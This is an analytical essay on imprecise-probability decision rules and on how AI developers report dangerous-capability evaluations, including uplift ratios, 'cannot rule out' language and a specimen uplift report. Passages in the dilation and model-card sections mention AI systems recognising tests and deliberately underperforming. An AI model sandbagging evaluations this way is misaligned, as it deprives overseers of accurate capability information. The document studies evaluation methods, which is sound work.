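Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options. They can differ when there are more, as Troffaes shows using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
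| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance only |

The worst-case rule chooses bet 5 because it guarantees 2.35, which is more than the lowest expected gain of any other bet. But bet 5 is not the best bet at any single probability. Taking bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% gives an expected gain of 2.4 whatever the coin's bias. Troffaes suggests that bet 5 should perhaps not count as optimal, which is an argument for E-admissibility.

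The three rules in the table leave fewer options as the evidence improves. The worst-case rule usually gives a single answer even under complete ignorance, so a reader can't tell from that answer how strong the evidence was.

Minimax regret has a different weakness: adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options it favours. At L = 2 it favours release over safeguards. Suppose the developer could also fund a defence programme whose net cost falls steadily from 3 if p is 0.006 to 0.2 if p is 0.84, because the programme recovers more of its cost when attacks are common. The maximum regret of release rises from 0.68 to 1.48, because the programme does much better than release at the upper bound. Safeguards still have a maximum regret of 0.99 and the programme has 2.99, so the rule now favours safeguards.

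*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives axioms for maximality and E-admissibility, but observes that people often choose a rule because it is familiar, convenient or easy to compute. An assessor could also wait for the results and choose the rule that gives the answer they want. At L = 2, they could use worst-case loss to justify safeguards or minimax regret to justify release, so they should commit to a rule before the results arrive.

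### What the calculation assumes about losses

All these rules treat the loss function as given, and in the release example it is a single number, L. For serious misuse, L may be as uncertain as the probability. If L is somewhere between 1.5 and 20, the break-even probability is between 0.05 and 0.67, and an interval for p would settle the choice only if it lay entirely outside that range. Safeguards may also remove only part of the loss. If they remove 60% of it and L is 2.5, the break-even probability rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

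People may also disagree about losses because different people bear them. Suppose the developer would pay 1 for safeguards and lose 1 if an attack succeeded, while the public would lose 0.2 because safeguards make the product less useful and 50 if an attack succeeded. The break-even probability is 1 for the developer and 0.004 for the public, so throughout the interval, releasing without safeguards is better for the developer and safeguards are better for the public. Further testing would not resolve this disagreement, so someone with authority over both parties has to decide whose losses count.

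The expected loss pL can summarize the risk from a whole population of attackers only if losses are additive, so that ten successful attacks are ten times as bad as one. Ten attacks may be worse than that if, for example, hospitals can cope with one attack but not with several. Suppose ten attackers each have a 30% chance of success, and the loss is the square of the number of successes. The expected loss is 11.1 if their outcomes are independent and 30 if they all succeed or fail together. With additive losses it would be 3 in both cases. When losses escalate, assessors therefore need to know whether a probability reflects chance that is independent for each attacker or uncertainty about something that affects them all.

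The loss also probably depends on more than the reported quantity. The same uplift ratio can mean few or many extra successes, depending on the success rate without AI, so an assessor who receives only ratios cannot write down the correct loss function.

Troffaes also states the assumption that the uncertain outcome doesn't depend on the decision. Releasing a model can violate this assumption by attracting people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. The analyst then has to give each decision its own probability bounds.

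### Significance levels and error bars as views of loss

Evaluators who report only whether a result is statistically significant are implicitly weighing losses, though they may think they are leaving that to the assessor. The significance level sets how often a test raises a false alarm and, for a given size of trial, how often it misses a real effect. Choosing between those errors is sensible only under some view of how bad each would be.

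Suppose an AI system is equally likely to have no effect or to have an effect that a trial would detect 80% of the time at a one-sided 5% significance level. The evaluator adds safeguards only if the result is significant. For a normally distributed test statistic, 5% is the best level only if a false alarm is about 2.7 times as bad as a missed danger. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best level is about 38%.

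| Significance level | False alarms when there is no effect | Misses when there is an effect | Expected loss, if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 1.03 |
| 38% | 38% | 1.5% | 0.26 |

Scientific journals have good reason to prefer the 5% level, because false discoveries mislead other researchers. Using that level here to decide about a dangerous capability would expose an assessor to about four times the expected loss. A smaller prior probability of danger would justify a stricter level, but the evaluator should state that probability rather than leave it implicit in a conventional threshold.

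Which error bars to draw also depends on the assessor's loss function. Suppose an assessor must choose how much harm to prepare for, and each unit of shortfall is k times as bad as each unit of excess. The best choice is the amount that harm exceeds with probability 1/(1 + k), which is the upper quartile if k is 3 and the 95th percentile if k is 19. An evaluator who draws only the interquartile bar, which covers the middle half of the distribution, leaves out the higher percentile that a more cautious assessor needs.

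Heavy tails make the omission worse. In the earlier example of yearly losses from misuse, both ends of the interquartile bar are at zero, although there is a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Even a bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile stops at $1 million, below the expected loss of $1.09 million.

Conditional value-at-risk averages the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. If those consist of a 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 4% chance of losing $1 million, the average is $20.8 million. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that this measure is not enough when the distribution is uncertain, because estimates are least reliable in the tail. They combine it with a credal set and guard against the worst distribution in the set. If the chance of a $100 million loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, and the other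 losses in the worst 5% are still $1 million, the average ranges from about $3 million to $60 million.

If the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, expected loss may have no finite upper bound. Suppose the loss is at least 1 and the probability that it exceeds x is x^−a, where a is uncertain.

| a | Median loss | Upper quartile | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3 |
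| 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | infinite |

The last two rows have nearly the same median and upper quartile. If the evidence cannot rule out a = 1, the worst-case rule favours any safeguard that removes the tail, at any finite price. Any cap on the loss makes the expected value finite, so it is more useful to ask what physically limits the loss and report how the decision changes with the cap than to dismiss the rule as unreasonable, as many people would.

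### Elga's objection and the case for sharp probabilities

Elga's two bets, described earlier, suggest that someone with an interval probability may turn down a certain gain. The same can happen in safety decisions. Suppose an attack will come by one of two routes, and the evidence leaves the probability of each anywhere from 0 to 1. Each route has a defence that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 25 if the attack comes that way. Buying both costs 20 and is certain to save 25. But an assessor who applies the worst-case rule to one defence at a time rejects both, because each might be wasted.

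An assessor with a single probability would never reject both defences, because the first is worth buying if the probability of its route is above 0.4, and the second is worth buying if that same probability is below 0.6. Elga concluded from examples like this that rational degrees of belief should be sharp, meaning single numbers.

The usual reply is to evaluate the two decisions together. "Buy both" is better than "buy neither" whichever route the attack takes, so every rule discussed here would reject "buy neither" when comparing complete plans. This works well for one assessor who can foresee both choices. It helps less when two committees control separate budgets, or when nobody expects the second choice. A sharp probability avoids the problem in those cases too, but with no evidence about the route, the assessor may buy only one defence because of an invented number.

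### Dilation and the value of a free test

Dilation raises a more practical objection. An interval dilates when it widens whatever the result of a test, as in Roger White's coin example. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the Bayesian result, due to Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision.

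Suppose the probability that an AI system has a dangerous capability is exactly 0.31 and L is 3. The break-even probability is 1/3, so the assessor would release the system, with an expected loss of 0.93. The assessor is then offered a free test that gives harmless systems a low score 70% of the time. Dangerous systems may hold back, so the rate at which they get a high score is known only to be between 10% and 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger becomes an interval of 0.13 to 0.57 after a high score and 0.06 to 0.37 after a low score.

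Both intervals extend above 1/3, so an assessor using the worst-case rule will add safeguards after either result, for a loss of 1. Before the test, that assessor would have accepted an additional loss of up to 0.07 to avoid seeing the result.

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) gives a condition under which this kind of widening, called dilation, occurs. The test has two accuracies, the chance that it detects a real danger and the chance that it clears a harmless case. If they add up to 1, the result is uninformative. If the evidence allows both a pair of accuracies that adds up to 1 and a pair that does not, dilation occurs whatever the starting probability. In the example, the test clears 70% of harmless systems and its detection rate could be 30%, which would make the result uninformative.

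Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply, as with the coin, that the wider interval is accurate because the assessor doesn't know whether a high score indicates danger, safety or neither. Dilation requires this kind of uncertainty about how the test result relates to the danger, so it doesn't affect a test whose accuracy is well established.

That reply defends the interval but not the decision to give something up to avoid seeing the test result, which comes from the worst-case rule. Troffaes notes that Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against the rule for decisions made in sequence. Under E-admissibility, release remains permissible after either score, so the assessor doesn't have to change the decision. An assessor who prefers the worst-case rule can avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan before the test. Releasing regardless of the score has an expected loss of 0.93. Adding safeguards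 only after a high score has an expected loss of between 0.58 and 1.08, depending on the detection rate. The worst-case rule therefore selects the plan to release regardless of the score, and the free test does no harm.

Some researchers would change the updating rule instead. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study alternatives to Bayes' rule under which intervals can shrink. An interval that shrank whatever the result would also be questionable, because the assessor could have predicted the narrowing without running the test.

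Evaluators can do more about dilation by studying the test. If they could show, perhaps using systems trained to underperform, that dangerous systems score high at least half the time, the intervals would become 0.43 to 0.57 after a high score and 0.06 to 0.24 after a low one. Either result would then settle the choice, so the assessor would have good reason to run the test.

### Rewarding honest intervals

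An assessor who relies on an evaluator's bounds would like to reward honest reporting. This is straightforward for single probabilities. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.31 expects a penalty of 0.214 for reporting 0.31 and 0.226 for reporting 0.20. A scoring rule is strictly proper if every forecaster does best in expectation by reporting exactly what they believe, as with the Brier score.

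In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), this means a rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones.

Suppose a forecaster's honest interval is 0.2 to 0.6, and the penalty is the average of the Brier scores at its two ends. The penalty is 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.4 instead gives penalties of 0.36 and 0.16, which are lower in both cases, so the forecaster has a reason to hide the uncertainty. The assessor could cut the interval's penalties to 0.30 and 0.15. But then a second forecaster, who believes the probability is exactly 0.4, would expect a penalty of 0.21 from reporting the interval and 0.24 from reporting 0.4, and would have a reason to exaggerate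 the uncertainty. Whatever pair of penalties the assessor sets for the interval, either some single probability does at least as well whether or not the event happens, or someone with a precise belief gains by reporting the interval.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce can't consistently hold both that accuracy is what makes degrees of belief rational and that those beliefs should often be imprecise. Others regard the impossibility as a feature of imprecision and have proposed different kinds of score. *Truthful Elicitation* describes one family, based on the Hurwicz criterion, in which the score depends on a chosen degree of caution.

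The theorem means that an assessor cannot rely on outcomes alone to reward honest intervals. Checking bounds against many outcomes helps only a little, because an interval from 0 to 1 always passes. The theorem does not show that honest intervals are worthless or that evaluators will lie.

Some parts of an evaluator's report can still be scored properly. A 95% credible interval comes from a single distribution, and an established score for such intervals is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better, and evaluators get the lowest expected score by reporting their actual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. In the uplift trial, this score could be used on a forecast of a repeat trial's result. The allowance for bias needs a different check, such as an outside review of the reasons for it or a later comparison of the stand-in exercises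 with a more realistic task.

A score that counts only serious errors can remove the incentive for honesty even when there is one true probability. Löhr and colleagues give an example with two outcomes whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the best report for the likelier outcome is 80%. If penalties below 0.5 don't count, the best report falls to about 61%, because the forecaster can give the unlikely outcome more weight without being penalized if the likelier one occurs. A cautious assessor should therefore ask for the honest probability first and apply caution afterwards, in the decision.

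The decision rule also creates incentives. Under the worst-case rule with L = 2.5, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards only needs to get the reported upper bound below 0.40. In the uplift trial, the upper bound is 0.84 with the full allowance for bias and 0.45 with none, so much of the pressure would be to reduce that allowance, the one input that no one can check against the trial data.

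## How evaluation results are reported for risk decisions

An assessor can question an allowance for bias only if the evaluator's report states it. Most assessors outside the developer get results from a system card (sometimes called a model card or model report), a document that the developer publishes with a new AI system describing the system and its tests. If the card gives only a ratio, a phrase or a grade, the assessor loses most of the information that an interval or a probability box would have shown.

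### What reporting rules ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One is whether a model card gives "uncertainty measures" and the number of runs. Others cover which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify the developer's conclusions, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret the results. If details are too sensitive to publish, the standard recommends showing them to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the card. The standard covers benchmarks but not uplift trials, and it assesses how well developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests. Going by the checklist, a card can satisfy the uncertainty criterion with a confidence interval and a number of runs, without bounding model error.

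The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is less specific. It lets them express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so a single word such as "moderate" is acceptable. But it asks them to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide how much risk to accept. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to report "uncertainty, limitations, and potential sources of error". This covers experimental variability and model error, but the guidance does not say what form the report should take.

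*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria, which were published later that year. For any one test, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 5 of 19. All three cards included a version of the same virology test. Google's was the only card with labelled confidence intervals for that test, but it omitted the human expert scores that the other two included. None of the cards included a concrete description of what would show its conclusions to be wrong.

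Confidence intervals would not have prevented one misleading result. OpenAI reported that its system o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test that asks for one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both systems a harder version that asks for every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to separate the two systems, in which case more runs would only have confirmed the tie.

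Even a labelled interval needs a note on which questions it covers and how the evaluator calculated it. When NIST analysed one science test, different statistical methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths.

### Ratios without intervals

AI evaluators often report results without indicating how uncertain they are. In a review of fairness tests for hiring tools, Wilson and colleagues found that 21 of 28 sets of results had no measure of variability.

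Uplift ratios are often reported this way too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 from a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025. The trial had eight to ten people per group, and the paper lists no statistics for it other than the ratios.

The uncertainty in the 2.53 ratio depends on how much participants' scores varied within each group. If each group had nine people and the standard deviation of their scores was 40% of the group's average, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be √(2 × 0.4² / 9), or 0.19. Allowing for the small groups, the 95% interval would run from about 1.7 to 3.8. If the standard deviation were 80% of the average, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 5.6.

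*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tracks a series of ratios across Anthropic's later cards. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's preset threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. These ratios compare scores for written protocols in trials of expert uplift, so the 1.82 and the 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 probably come from different exercises.

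Anterola and colleagues object that the ratios are "small-sample point estimates reported without confidence intervals", and that both the approach to 2 and the later reversal may be noise. They are right. With nine people per group and the smaller of the two spreads above, the interval around 1.97 would run from 1.3 to 2.9. A system with a true ratio of 2.3 would have a measured ratio below 2 in about 23% of trials. They also point out that AI systems increasingly recognise tests and may underperform in them, and a confidence interval would not account for this.

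In the newest cards they summarise, from April 2026, verbal descriptions replace the ratio. OpenAI describes the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 as "modest". Anthropic reports that no single plan made with Claude Mythos Preview was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for hacking tests, based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer would have to add safeguards once the lower confidence bound on the system's completion rate was above zero. They want to prevent a single lucky run from triggering this requirement, but with the type of interval they specify, any success puts the lower bound above zero. One completion in ten trials gives a lower bound of 0.25%. A threshold of 5% would work better, since a system would then need at least three completions in ten trials to trigger the requirement. They also list the success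 rate of systems that failed all ten trials as below 5%, although ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

Their treatment of expected harm is more useful. They estimate that public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage, and they acknowledge that this single number rests on rough assumptions. The estimate is proportional to a baseline of $500 billion, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Uncertainty in the baseline alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. They also report which conclusions hold despite this uncertainty, which helps an assessor more than the $67.9 billion estimate does. The figure for public access stays above their reference level of $1 billion across the whole range, while the conclusion about access for vetted users depends on the assumptions.

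### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased system GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first system at that level.

A developer who says it cannot rule out a success rate above the limit is claiming only that the upper bound is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 20%. A system that failed all ten tasks has a 95% upper bound of 26%, and one that solved seven of ten has a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. The evaluator cannot rule out a rate above 20% for either system, or for one that nobody has tested, although the evidence shows that the second system's rate is above 20%.

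"No evidence that the system exceeds the limit" is the opposite claim and concerns only the lower bound. Both statements are true of the system that failed ten times, so a developer can sound cautious or reassuring about the same result. OpenAI combined the two for GPT-5, saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system had reached its High level for biological risk, but treating it as High as a precaution.

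A finding that developers "cannot rule out" a capability is a sensible trigger for safeguards, because weak testing then leads to more caution. But an assessor cannot compare that finding with a break-even probability, or tell from it whether another test would help. One more sentence would give the assessor enough information to do both: "With 95% confidence, the success rate is at most 26%, and our limit is 20%."

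That sentence needs a limit with a definite meaning, because more data will not resolve doubt about what a threshold means. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to systems that "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote of its threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

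### Verbal grades and their readers

Developers and evaluators also grade risk in words such as "low" or "very low". If an evaluator uses "very low" for a probability of one in 10,000 and the assessor takes it to mean one in 100, the assessor will overestimate the expected harm a hundredfold, and neither will notice.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses words for probabilities in its reports, such as "very likely" for those above 90%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues surveyed members of the public in 24 countries and found that readers took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between terms.

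Some evaluators may leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments published in 2020, with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty in numbers or words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. These results are a good reason to report a numerical range.

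Neither study tested probability boxes or AI risk assessors. Both measured interpretation and trust among ordinary readers, not the quality of decisions. An assessor with technical training might do better with a range, or might look only at the end that supports a decision already made. How results are reported also gets little attention in AI risk management. Ziosi and colleagues left communication and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

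A single grade can also combine the level of harm with the level of uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card", whose usefulness they describe as untested, and fill one in for an AI system that ranks job applicants. The overall grade is "very high risk", based on moderate harm and high uncertainty, so a reader who sees only the grade can't tell that the harm is moderate.

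The details on the card have problems too. It calls random variation minimal because the average fairness ratio is known to within 0.01, although ratios in individual cases ranged from 0.04 to 1. It also says that unfair outcomes occur 54% to 57% of the time, a range that accounts only for sampling error. Elsewhere in the paper, Wilson and colleagues calculate that another common definition of unfairness lowers the figure to about 21%, and they give an interval probability of 20% to 57% to cover both definitions. An assessor needs that wider interval, but the card omits it.

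### Amazon's threshold study

Gupta and colleagues, including Amazon staff and outside weapons specialists, tested an unreleased AI system to see whether it helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They set the criteria for material uplift before collecting data, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

In most domains, the study's 527 participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group spent a day planning with only the internet and public tools, then revised their plans on a second day with the AI system. A second group planned without the system, and a third used it from the start. This design measures help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI, and another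 expert joined when scores differed too much.

The study counted uplift as material if the AI-assisted plans did better on at least one measure by at least 10% of the scale, and the difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for both new and revised plans. The study also recorded how often experts rated the AI system's instructions as expert-level, and how likely they thought the plans were to cause mass casualties.

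| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Mass casualties, technical experts | Mass casualties, operational experts | Limit for mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | Not assessed | Not assessed | None |

The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon responded by adding training data and content filters aimed at that kind of misuse. Gupta and colleagues report that the system was below the thresholds when retested, but they give no figures.

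### What a yes-or-no finding discards

The design is among the strongest of the uplift studies so far, but "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. Suppose the AI system raises scores on one measure by 10 out of 100 points, the smallest gain that counts. With groups of 45 and 92 people, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correction for 30 measures, the new plans would pass about 35% of the time. The revised plans would pass half the time if individual changes between the two days had a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors in the two comparisons were independent, both would pass in about 17% of studies. A true gain of 15 points would pass in about 83% of studies.

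Under those assumptions, a "no" makes a gain of 15 points on that measure unlikely but is only weak evidence against a gain of 10. A system that helped on several measures would have more chances to pass. An upper confidence bound on each gain would have shown the assessor how much uplift was consistent with the data.

The Bonferroni correction contributes to the problem. The study starts from the assumption that AI doesn't help, so the correction makes uplift harder to find, and more so with each added measure. Correcting this way is reasonable for someone who worries mainly about false alarms, but probably not for an assessor of mass-casualty weapons. If the study instead started from the assumption that the capability is present, the correction would make it harder to wrongly clear a system.

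Whether biological plans fell under the 4% limit on mass casualties depended on which expert panel's average the study used. It compared each limit with the lower of the two panels' averages, which for biological plans was 2.6%. The operational experts' average was 19.6%. If each panel had judged a different obstacle and an attacker had to overcome both, the lower average would be the Fréchet upper bound on the probability of overcoming both. But the instructions asked both panels about the plan as a whole, so these look like two estimates of the same probability. An interval from 3% to 20% would have shown the disagreement.

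The limit is also uncertain. It comes from the 4 of 89 known biological plots that caused ten or more casualties. The cutoff was ten because no plot had caused a hundred. The 95% interval for 4 in 89 is about 1% to 11%.

The "no" leaves out other results. In the chemical domain, AI improved the operational side of revised plans by almost enough to count. In at least one domain, AI had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans.

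Reducing a result to a single level has similar drawbacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, describes one way to do this in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The method plots an AI system's success rate against task difficulty and sets the system's level at the difficulty where the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular concedes that this loses nuance, but argues that decision-makers often need one number. With ten attempts at each difficulty, a single success is enough to reach 10%. A system that succeeds 5% of the time would reach that rate in 40% of tests, and a system that succeeds 15% of the time would miss it in 20%. Reporting the success rates just above and below the chosen level would show how close the system was to being assigned a different one.

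### Two ways to describe the evidence

In a brief published by Georgetown's CSET, Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it. Lohn also suggests asking how certain an expert is of each outcome, but prefers the wording about evidence. That preference is sensible because an expert who is 20% certain that harm will occur may automatically answer that they are 80% certain it won't, which would hide how much they don't know.

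The two questions would make "cannot rule out" much more informative. If a developer answers that the evidence is weak both for and against the danger, the assessor should ask for better tests. If the evidence for it is strong and the evidence against it is weak, the assessor should ask for safeguards.

Risk scientists instead propose attaching a statement about the strength of knowledge to each probability. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the analyst grades the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak, considering for example how reliable the data are and how much the assumptions simplify reality. A careful study with poor data still gets "weak", because the grade doesn't measure the quality of the work. The assessor then knows that better data could change the answer. Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among specialists that probabilities are best communicated with such statements,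 but also a strong need for evidence about what works.

Lohn's questions show which way the evidence points and how much is missing, but not why it is missing. A strength-of-knowledge statement can explain why, but not how far or in which direction the estimate might be wrong. In the earlier trial with 36 participants, "weak knowledge" would fairly describe what the analyst knew about bias, but the assessor would still need the bounds of 0.006 and 0.84 to see how much the bias could matter. Different readers may also interpret "weak" differently. An evaluator can achieve most of the aims of both proposals by giving a reason for each bound.

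### A specimen report

This invented report on an uplift trial fits on about half a page.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does the AI system raise the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure? |
| Results | Internet only: 10 of 100 people (10%). Internet and AI system: 24 of 100 people (24%). |
| Estimate | A gain of 14 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.4. |
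| Sampling error | The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 24 points. |
| Bounds including bias | 1 to 36 points. These bounds have no confidence level, because the allowances for bias are judgements. |
| Source of the lower bound | The lower end of the confidence interval, minus 3 points. The stand-in omits one step with which AI may help less. |
| Source of the upper bound | The upper end of the confidence interval, plus 12 points. Participants had only two hours of training with the AI system, and skilled users may gain more. |
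| Dependence | The evaluator treated participants as independent because each worked alone. The results count people who finished the whole procedure, so nobody had to multiply success rates for separate steps. The bounds include each allowance in full, so they hold even if bias and sampling error are related. |
| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for the stand-in procedure. Weak for the real one, because nobody has compared the two. |
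| Limit | 30 points, fixed before the trial. The estimate is below the limit and the upper bound is above it, so the trial does not settle whether the system exceeds it. |
| What would change this | Evidence that more training adds no more than 5 points would lower the upper bound to 29 and settle the question. Four times as many participants, with the same success rates, would lower it only to 31. A new version of the AI system would need a new trial. |
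| Not covered | How many people will attempt the real procedure, and how much harm each success would cause. |
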